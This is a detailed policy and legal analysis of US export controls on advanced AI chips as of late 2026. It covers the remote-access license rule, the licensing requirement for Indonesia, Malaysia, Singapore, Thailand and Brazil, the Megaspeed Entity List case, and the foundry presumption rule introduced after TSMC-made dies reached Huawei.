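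### The 90 days for existing services

Some data centers were already providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country firms when the rule appeared. BIS gave them 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The EAR generally allows 90 days just to decide a license application, and some delays don't count toward that time. An operator that spent December working out whether it was above the limit could miss the deadline even if BIS eventually approved its application.

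WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a license would lift. The gap seems to come from how BIS built the control. A data center that already had Chinese customers on November 19 and keeps them is not changing the use of its chips, so it is hard to identify a new export or transfer for BIS to license. That may be why BIS threatens future restrictions instead of calling the continued service a violation. Losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine for a data center that needs them every few years.

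In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let bona fide operators keep using installed chips "until further notice". The November rule appears to end that permission for operators above the limit. If one Chinese customer uses most of a data center above the limit, an operator applying for a license must also tell BIS about an arrangement that the agency now says was unlawful from the start.

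### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excluded computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommending videos.

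To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It can base its suggestions on users' behavior, their past transactions or the features of the items. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. Ranking videos for TikTok could therefore be exempt, but running a ByteDance chatbot would not. The supplier must also file an online report that identifies the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

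The law firms describe the exclusion differently, which could change the result for mixed use. Suppose a data center rents ByteDance 1,000 H100s for recommendations and another 100 for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes an exclusion for computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, so only the 100 chatbot chips would count, well below the limit. WilmerHale describes an exclusion for a data center that provides computing power only for such a system. Read strictly, that description would make all 1,100 chips count, with an aggregate TPP of about 17.4 million.

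The exclusion will be hard to check. The same H100 can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and operators often can't see what their customers' programs do. Developers also increasingly use language models inside recommender systems, for example to write a description of each video before ranking it. BIS will probably have to decide whether that makes the whole system one that generates content.

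Katten also found that the regulatory text and the preamble appear to conflict. The regulatory text excludes recommender systems, but according to the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Courts normally give the regulatory text more weight than the preamble, so the exclusion should hold. Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

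### Chips inside foreign-made equipment

A seller that knows of the restricted use can't rely on the de minimis rule. Suppose a German manufacturer builds a portable data center in which controlled US-origin chips make up 20 percent of the value, a share low enough to keep the data center outside the EAR for most destinations. Under Note 2 to section 744.24(a)(1), the manufacturer can't use that exclusion if it knows, at any point in the chain of development, production or use, that the equipment will serve restricted-country firms above the limit.

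Few AI servers would have benefited from the de minimis rule anyway, because the chips usually make up most of their value. The change matters more for large systems in which power supplies, cooling and buildings make up much of the price. The change also refers to US-origin items, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Those chips are generally subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, and National Law Review says they remain so after a manufacturer puts them into a foreign-made server.

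### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service, often one that a foreign company provides to another, and that its statutory authority for all parts of the rule is unclear. Jones Day likewise describes the rule as extending export controls to services provided using items.

Part of this argument concerns the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. The current Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority to cover remote access through cloud computing, and WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the bill that the agency thought it needed a new law. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

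A failed bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute allows. Congress leaves many bills unfinished for lack of time, and agencies often seek explicit powers to avoid defending implied ones in court. BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it interpreted the regulations of the time, which BIS can amend, and came nine years before Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act.

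The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". This makes sense as policy because a ban on buying chips achieves less if the same company can rent them in another country. But the phrase does not identify a legal power for the control, which has to come from the 2018 Act. In another rule from November 2026, BIS says the Act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to list end uses that threaten national security, and to restrict shipments of controlled items for those uses.

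That language supports the license requirement at the time of sale fairly well. A dealer who ships a physical chip knowing what the buyer will use it for needs permission because of that use. BIS's end-use controls on weapons and supercomputers work the same way, and none of them depends on whether the end user touches the machine.

The requirement to get a license when customers change is easier to challenge. BIS can point to its definition of a transfer (in-country), which includes a change in end use. An operator could answer that it ran a cloud service on the chips before the Hangzhou contract and still does. The outcome would depend on how specifically a court defined the use. BIS's detailed description of the restricted use helps its case, but an agency can't give itself unlimited power over foreign services by defining more of them as end uses of American goods.

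BIS has less support for the 90-day demand on existing services, because the demand applies even if nothing is exported or transferred after the rule took effect. BIS also extends the control to customers who only provide finished models to Chinese firms, which is only distantly related to regulating where a chip goes.

A direct court challenge would be difficult because the Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for public comment and judicial review. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory powers or had violated the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and contest the rule in its defense. Foreign data centers also need BIS's goodwill to get future chips, so those with the best arguments may prefer to raise them in comments or apply for a license.

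## Licenses for five diversion-risk countries and the Megaspeed case

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to nearly any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not anyone will use the chips remotely. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to be diverted to buyers who could not get them directly.

BIS had already extended its license requirement for AI chips from China to 43 countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The article links the extension to China's use of other countries as transshipment points. From then on, a dealer needed a license to sell H100 servers to a bank in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan, though BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of approval.

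The five countries in the new rule were in none of those groups. A dealer could send any number of H100s to Kuala Lumpur without a BIS license, unless the headquarters rule or an end-use control applied.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to close that gap in its last days with a license requirement for the whole world. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. It covered the most powerful chips, the servers that contain them, and the weights of the most advanced AI models, and it sorted countries into three tiers:

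- Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have bought chips for use in those countries without a quota.
- Macau and the D:5 countries would have continued to face a presumption of denial.
- All other countries, including the five that BIS singled out in 2026, would have had quotas.

The basic quota for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 49,900 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count toward it. A data center company that passed a security review could have installed the equivalent of roughly 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. The large American cloud companies could have applied for a single approval covering many countries, but only if they put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

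BIS never enforced these limits. Most of them were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risks, reports that BIS dropped the rule 48 hours earlier, calling its requirements "burdensome". The law firm Pillsbury recounts that the Commerce Department announced the decision in a press release. A press release can't amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so the rule remained in the Code. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, found that the rule was still there a year later and that BIS was declining to enforce it. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

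The replacement covers far fewer countries. A buyer in India or Poland, both in the old middle tier, now needs no license based on its location. But the new requirement is stricter for small buyers in the five countries. An Indonesian university's order for 50 H100s would have fallen within the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance, but the supplier now has to apply for a license.

### The requirement for the five countries

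BIS put the new requirement in section 742.6 of the EAR, with its other controls based on item and destination. It covers exports and reexports to the five countries and transfers within them. A Singapore reseller with H200 servers in its warehouse therefore needs a license to ship them to Jakarta or sell them to a local hospital. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies regardless of how the buyer will use the items. Like most controls of this kind, it does not depend on what the seller knows.

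Most license exceptions are unavailable. According to National Law Review, BIS decides applications case by case and considers three factors: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement. Buyers have little influence over the last two, so a careful data center company in Malaysia could lose an order because BIS is dissatisfied with Malaysian customs. That risk gives the company a reason to press its government for better controls.

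The table compares how chips such as the H200 are treated in different places. The review policies for places outside the five countries come from A&O Shearman's account. The table omits the headquarters rule and the end-use controls.

| Destination | Does location alone require a license? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some sales to China and Macau |
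| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, except those also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless all the parties have prior approval | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the US-headquarters exclusion applies | Case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and India | No | None needed |

A bank in Singapore now faces a less favorable written policy than a bank in Saudi Arabia. The difference may be small in practice if BIS approves most applications for Singapore, but a presumption of approval gives a seller some basis for promising a delivery date.

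The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Smugglers can move their business to a country that the rule doesn't cover, so a fixed list would become less useful over time. The drawback is that an investor who starts a data center in the Philippines today can't be sure its chips will still be license-free when the building is ready. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system, and says it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

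### The exclusion for American companies

Sellers don't need a license under the five-country requirement if either the ultimate consignee or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among the companies that qualify. Only one of the two parties has to qualify, which helps American companies that keep their servers in another company's building. If a Malaysian firm receives the servers but an American cloud company is the end user, the exclusion appears to apply.

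In return, the seller must file a monthly report with BIS under the new section 743.10. National Law Review lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the ECCN, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock number (SKU)
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. Sellers had to report their shipments of November 19 to 30 by December 1, which left one day for anything shipped on November 30. The exclusion depends on these reports, so a seller that misses one risks having made an unlicensed export. The term "additional end users" might also cover cloud customers, since BIS calls a cloud customer a "remote end user" elsewhere in the rule. If it does, a large cloud company's supplier would have to report thousands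 of names that it doesn't have.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that other controls still apply when the exclusion does. For example, a company headquartered in California with an ultimate parent in Shenzhen meets the wording of the exclusion, but the headquarters rule still requires a license to send chips to its Singapore office. An American cloud company can install 10,000 H200s in Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent more than 757 of them to a Chinese company. The firm adds that President Trump has spoken of possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

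The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Thai competitor must wait for a license and may not get it, while an American company in Thailand can order the same servers at once. The exclusion also doesn't limit how much American companies can build in any one of these countries. The AI Diffusion Rule favored American companies too, but its 7 percent limit would have restricted how much they built in each country.

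### Separate terms for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated its own arrangement. Sellers had needed a license to send advanced AI chips there since 2023 because the country was in Group D:4. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would move the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group with much wider access to controlled goods. BIS also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a license (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026).

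The UAE's removal from Group D:4 would normally have ended the license requirement for every buyer in the country, but the November rule kept the requirement by naming the UAE separately. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions involving "only certain preapproved entities", so a seller apparently needs a license if an approved company buys through an unapproved distributor.

BIS justified the July change by citing the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States, and its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. A country's terms therefore depend on its wider relations with Washington as well as on how much diversion occurs there.

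The other five governments might want a similar list of approved buyers. BIS abolished a special status for trusted data centers when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but its general program for validated end users remains. Singapore has already begun talks. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, met Kessler, the head of BIS, and that the two governments agreed on November 17 to work on "continued trusted access" for users in Singapore.

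### Megaspeed and the timing of a named listing

BIS can investigate suspicious companies and put them on the Entity List instead of requiring licenses for exports to a whole country. It did this with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding and November 2025, and that Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

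The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

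BIS acted 17 months after Nvidia did, and nearly two years or more after the investigation began. All of the hardware in Bloomberg's total had arrived by then. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 H100s, more than twice the basic three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country. The total includes imports from the five months after Nvidia stopped selling, so some of the imports may have been servers that Nvidia's customers already had in stock.

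The listing requires a license for anything subject to the EAR that goes to the seven companies, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. That makes it hard for Megaspeed to get new chips or American spare parts, but it doesn't recover the hardware the company already has.

BIS could list Megaspeed without proving that it had diverted anything. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the agency's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the listing did not identify the products or the recipients. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On November 12, it said it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make an inventory of its chips. A full count would help show whether any chips had physically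 left its data centers, but not who had used them remotely.

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. News reports on the listing mention no charges, and the departments promised action only over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing by all legal means. The listing seems inconsistent with BIS's approval of 75,000 H200-class chips for Alibaba in China.

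The scope of the listing is also disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, noticed that the listing lacks the footnote BIS often uses to extend a ban to foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS is right about AI chips, because the advanced computing foreign direct product rule already covers nearly all of them. The missing footnote still matters for less advanced foreign-made goods that a data center needs, such as network switches, if no other rule brings them under the EAR.

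### Why the listing took so long

The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain the delay, and he had proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay and questioned whether Nvidia had made a serious effort to know its customer. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

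Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, since it warns the target. That explains little here, because Megaspeed would presumably have noticed when Nvidia stopped selling to it in mid-2025. President Trump attributed Lutnick's general reluctance to tighten controls to a wish to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026). If diplomacy can delay a listing, a company's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence of whether the government suspects it.

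### The case for licensing a whole country

Under the new requirement, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a license for every shipment to Singapore or Malaysia from 2023 on. Before the first server arrived, BIS could have asked who would use the chips, instead of investigating after billions of dollars' worth had been delivered. The headquarters rule offered less protection because it depends on ownership. Megaspeed's immediate parent, Swiftdata, is also in Singapore, so to apply the rule a seller would have had to find out who owned Swiftdata.

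A license requirement also covers companies that don't exist yet. A smuggler whose company is on the Entity List can register another one, and BIS then has to gather evidence again. US prosecutors have described cases in which smugglers used dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China, so even a check after delivery can fail.

A license requirement might not have stopped Megaspeed. In 2023 the company was new and had no bad record, and it later advertised its status as an official Nvidia partner. An overworked licensing officer might well have approved its first orders. But BIS could have refused any later application, and it would have had a running total of the company's purchases.

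Supporters of tighter controls often cite Singapore's sales figures. The country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says this is because most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. The gap is weak evidence of smuggling, since a company can be billed in Singapore for servers it lawfully installs elsewhere. For the same reason, BIS can't tell from sales records where the chips are.

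### Objections and local measures

The rule mainly burdens buyers who have done nothing wrong. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* reports that shipments are stalling while companies and their suppliers work out what the rule requires. Singapore buyers must give suppliers details of later sales and remote users, which the buyers may not have. Several suppliers, including Nvidia, have reportedly paused or reduced shipments to Singapore, though the government says those reports are unconfirmed. According to the article, companies that comply early can also gain an advantage by establishing themselves as trusted traders.

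Wong expects Singapore to manage the loss of transshipment business. He is more concerned about chips for local companies and data centers, and says his government already tracks how they deploy them. This tracking weakens the case for requiring a license for chips that will stay in Singapore, if BIS can check the government's records. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong has promised action against businesses that use the country to evade them, and has offered to help US officials with checks. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, and looked into whether Megaspeed had made false declarations when buying servers. US officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June.

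Malaysia has more to lose from a slowdown because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told operators to comply with the US rules and continue their projects, saying that only the most advanced chips are affected. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance US-origin AI chips. The Vanguard USA reports that data centers there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

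The day after the Megaspeed listing, the Malaysian government said it would advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). This advice goes further than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but not the leasing of space.

On December 1, Johari told Malaysia's Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the US government for a list of the importers so that customs officers can check whether the equipment later leaves the country. His admission supports BIS's view that it can't rely on local enforcement alone. BIS should soon have much of the information he wants from license applications and the monthly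 reports on American companies. US law generally keeps such filings from the public, so the two governments would need to agree on how Malaysia could use them.

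## The foundry rule after TSMC-made dies reached Huawei

A company that can't buy an advanced AI chip can try to have one made. Most chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, which makes the dies, and often hire a contractor to package and test them. BIS calls such a contractor an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). A foundry knows a die's size and the process used to make it, but foundries long relied on the customer to tell them how fast the finished chip would be and who would use it.

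### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The US put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to Reuters (2025), the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the list at the time.

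Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nanometers or below that could be used for AI. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) noted a later TechInsights report that TSMC had also made critical parts of the 910C, Huawei's next AI processor.

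Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies of this design and that they probably went to Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, valued Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million. If both figures are right, Huawei obtained the dies for about $170 each.

Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so that figure is consistent with the estimated value of the wafers. A $1 billion penalty would be more than three times the record, the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling disk drives to Huawei. In February 2026, a $252 million penalty against the toolmaker Applied Materials ranked second in BIS's history, according to Korea JoongAng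 Daily's *U.S. firm, Korean subsidiary to pay $252M penalty for illegal exports* (2026). In August 2026, the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still described the TSMC penalty as "potential". No charge or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Under the foreign direct product rules, TSMC needs a license to make chips for Huawei, or to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argues that TSMC should not have made this die for any Chinese company, because the design was plainly for AI. If he is right, TSMC would have needed a license even if Sophgo had kept every die. Sophgo's deception might then reduce the penalty, but it would not be a complete defense, because most civil violations carry strict liability.

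### What a foundry must presume

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to help foundries spot orders for restricted chips by telling them to treat a chip as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later found two weaknesses in this test. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

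In a rule of January 16, 2025, BIS replaced this approach with a presumption that foundries and OSATs had to apply from January 31. Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, they must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers if it was made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or if it has non-planar transistors. A designer therefore can't avoid 3A090.a just by calling a less powerful chip a gaming product.

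BIS chose the manufacturing process as the starting point because a foundry can check it immediately. A chip's processing performance is difficult to work out from its design file, and the foundry's contract with the customer may forbid analyzing the file.

The presumption applies only to foundries and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), and it does not cover finished boards and servers. A distributor that later sells the packaged chip classifies it by its actual performance.

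### Approved and authorized designers

One way for a foundry to overcome the presumption is to get a data sheet or similar statement from the chip's designer, showing that the chip's TPP and performance density put it outside 3A090.a. The foundry may rely on that document only if the designer is "approved" or "authorized".

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and listed by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. To join the list, a designer sends BIS details of its ownership, its links to governments and militaries, and the advanced chips it expects to design. It must also agree to let US officials inspect its sites. A committee of several agencies decides, and can later suspend or revoke the approval. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can't apply.

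Authorized status was meant to keep trade moving while BIS vetted more companies. A designer qualifies without any decision by BIS if it meets three conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of close US partners.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent there.
- It agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry will pass on to BIS.

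Under the original deadline, these conditions alone were enough only until April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it submitted the application. A designer that applies on December 31 would stay authorized until June 29, 2027, while one that applied on October 1 would lose the status on March 30, 2027. This penalizes companies that applied early, unless BIS approves them before their authorized status ends.

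BIS wrote in its summary of the extension that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", but Note 1 itself contains no such deadline. A designer founded in 2027 could apparently still apply and be authorized for 180 days. An existing designer would be unwise to rely on that reading, since BIS might reject a late application.

A data sheet cannot overcome the presumption for chips that actually are in 3A090.a, such as the H100. For these, the January 2025 rule instead let foundries use certain license exceptions if the designer was approved or authorized. One of those exceptions, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, remains available and covers shipments for development, production or storage outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

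### Counting transistors

A foundry can also overcome the presumption without relying on the designer, by showing that the finished package has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip. Either the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests to the transistor count, or an OSAT approved by BIS packages the die and attests to the count. BIS's first list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no similar list of approved foundries.

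The limit depends on whether the package contains HBM and on when the export or transfer is completed.

| Year completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Unclear |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The 2028 entry is unclear because BIS set the 35 billion limit for exports completed "in 2027" and the next limit for "2029 or thereafter". Under a literal reading, the limit for packages without HBM returns to 30 billion in 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to apply that year as well.

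Another paragraph of Note 1 contains a more obvious mistake. Its wording has foundries presume that chips *below* these limits are controlled, which contradicts the rest of the note. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clearly meant "exceeding", the word used in the preamble, but it repeated the mistake when it reprinted the note in February 2025.

To estimate the transistor count, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. It adds up all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer can't lower the count by splitting a large design into several small dies. This method tends to overestimate the count because real chips are rarely packed as tightly as the process allows. In a close case, the foundry may, with the customer's permission, use design software to estimate the actual count from the chip's layout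 file.

BIS considers a chip with a transistor count below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but that will be less true as the limits rise. Nvidia's L4, which is in 3A090.a, has about 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM. That is just above the 2027 limit but below the 2029 limit, so from 2029 a foundry could overcome the presumption for a similar chip from an unknown company. The chip would still legally be in 3A090.a, but the foundry would have less reason to notice.

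### A 40-billion-transistor chip from an unknown designer

Suppose a startup that TSMC has never dealt with orders a chip in December 2026. The die measures 400 square millimeters, and the process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter, so the estimated count is 40 billion. The package will contain no HBM. The startup says the chip is for factory cameras and has a TPP of 1,200, well below any TPP limit in 3A090.

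TSMC must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a data center chip, whatever the startup says. It checks the approved list and doesn't find the startup there, so the next step depends on where the startup is based.

If the startup has its headquarters in Toronto and no parent company elsewhere, it can be an authorized designer, since Canada is in Groups A:1 and A:5. Once the startup agrees to provide the required information, TSMC can accept its data sheet and ship the chip without a license, regardless of the transistor count.

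If the startup is in Manila, it can't be authorized, because the Philippines is in neither group. TSMC then has to rely on the transistor count, and 40 billion is too high. If the layout file shows that the chip has only 28 billion, an approved OSAT can package it and attest to the count. Otherwise TSMC needs a license to send the chip anywhere, even to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan.

Waiting for the higher limits wouldn't help, because even in 2029 the transistor count must be below 40 billion, and this chip has exactly 40 billion. The startup's best options are to apply for approved status or ask TSMC to apply for a license. Its claim about the chip's TPP may be true, but TSMC can't rely on it until the government has reviewed the company.

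### Reports and customer screening

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers, including chips they must presume to be 3A090.a. They don't have to file these reports for approved designers. Each report identifies the designer, gives the name and quantity of each product sold, and includes a screening form with 21 questions about the designer. The latest reports, for August through October 2026, were due on November 30.

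Most of the questions are simple, such as whether the designer has no website, uses an email address without the company's domain name, or has ordered more than a company of its size would need. Others take more work, because the foundry must find out whether the designer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a company on a US restricted-party list, and whether any company in the designer's corporate group is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

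OSATs don't file the quarterly reports, but the presumption also applies to them when they ship a chip. An approved OSAT is responsible for the transistor count it attests to, must keep records, and must accept inspections by US officials. An OSAT that is not on the list can still package chips, but its attestation of the transistor count has no effect under Note 1, so designers without approved or authorized status have a strong reason to avoid using one.

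BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because many companies design such chips but only a few can make them. It expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more license applications a year.

### The doubt about enforcement

The January 2025 rule set out how foundries should classify chips, but the AI Diffusion Rule had added the worldwide license requirement for those chips to section 742.6. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a license to send advanced dies to an unknown company in Malaysia. It still needed one for China and for restricted-country firms, but a front company would hide its connection to either.

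Senator Elizabeth Warren made this point in a July 2026 letter, arguing that BIS had recreated the conditions Huawei had exploited (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Kessler had testified that a foundry would break the rules by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company, but that is little protection if the foundry has no duty to find out whether the customer is a front. The Miami Herald reported that Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had asked BIS in June to deal with custom chips that Chinese firms' subsidiaries order from foundries.

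BIS said in its February 2025 correction that chips covered by Note 1 had needed a license worldwide since January 31, under the foundry rule's own timetable. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule was not due to apply until months later. BIS could therefore have answered that the foundry requirement was separate, but it did not do so in its May and June 2026 guidance, which covered the headquarters rule and not foundries.

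The gap may have done little harm, since Moolenaar wrote in August that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. He suggested that BIS either confirm in guidance that the requirement still applied, or rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and put a separate foundry requirement in section 744.23. BIS did the latter in November.

### The November 2026 changes

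Section 744.23 now requires a license to ship an advanced 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, which settles the dispute for future shipments.

BIS also made the presumption harder to overcome. According to National Law Review, a foundry can no longer use a transistor count to overcome it if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, or any country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. Either condition is enough, so the foundry has to check both. For example, it can't use a count for chips designed by a German company's Vietnamese office, because Vietnam is in Group D:1, but it may be able to accept a data sheet if the German company is authorized.

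The table shows the position of designers that are not on the approved list and have no parent in another country.

| Designer's location | Can it be authorized? | Can a low transistor count overcome the presumption? | Can it apply for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

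Holland & Knight singles out Israel, which has a large chip design industry but is in neither Group A:1 nor A:5. The firm expects Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Israel has also long been in Group D:4, so its designers appear to lose the transistor-count routes. A Tel Aviv startup that designs a small camera chip for cars would then need approved status, or its foundry would need a license. A designer in Abu Dhabi could be better off, because BIS moved the United Arab Emirates to Group A:5 in July.

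The change affects Chinese designers most because they can be neither approved nor authorized. Until November, TSMC could make a television chip with 3 billion transistors for a company in Shenzhen if an approved OSAT packaged it and attested to the transistor count. TSMC now apparently has to treat that chip as a data center processor and apply for a license.

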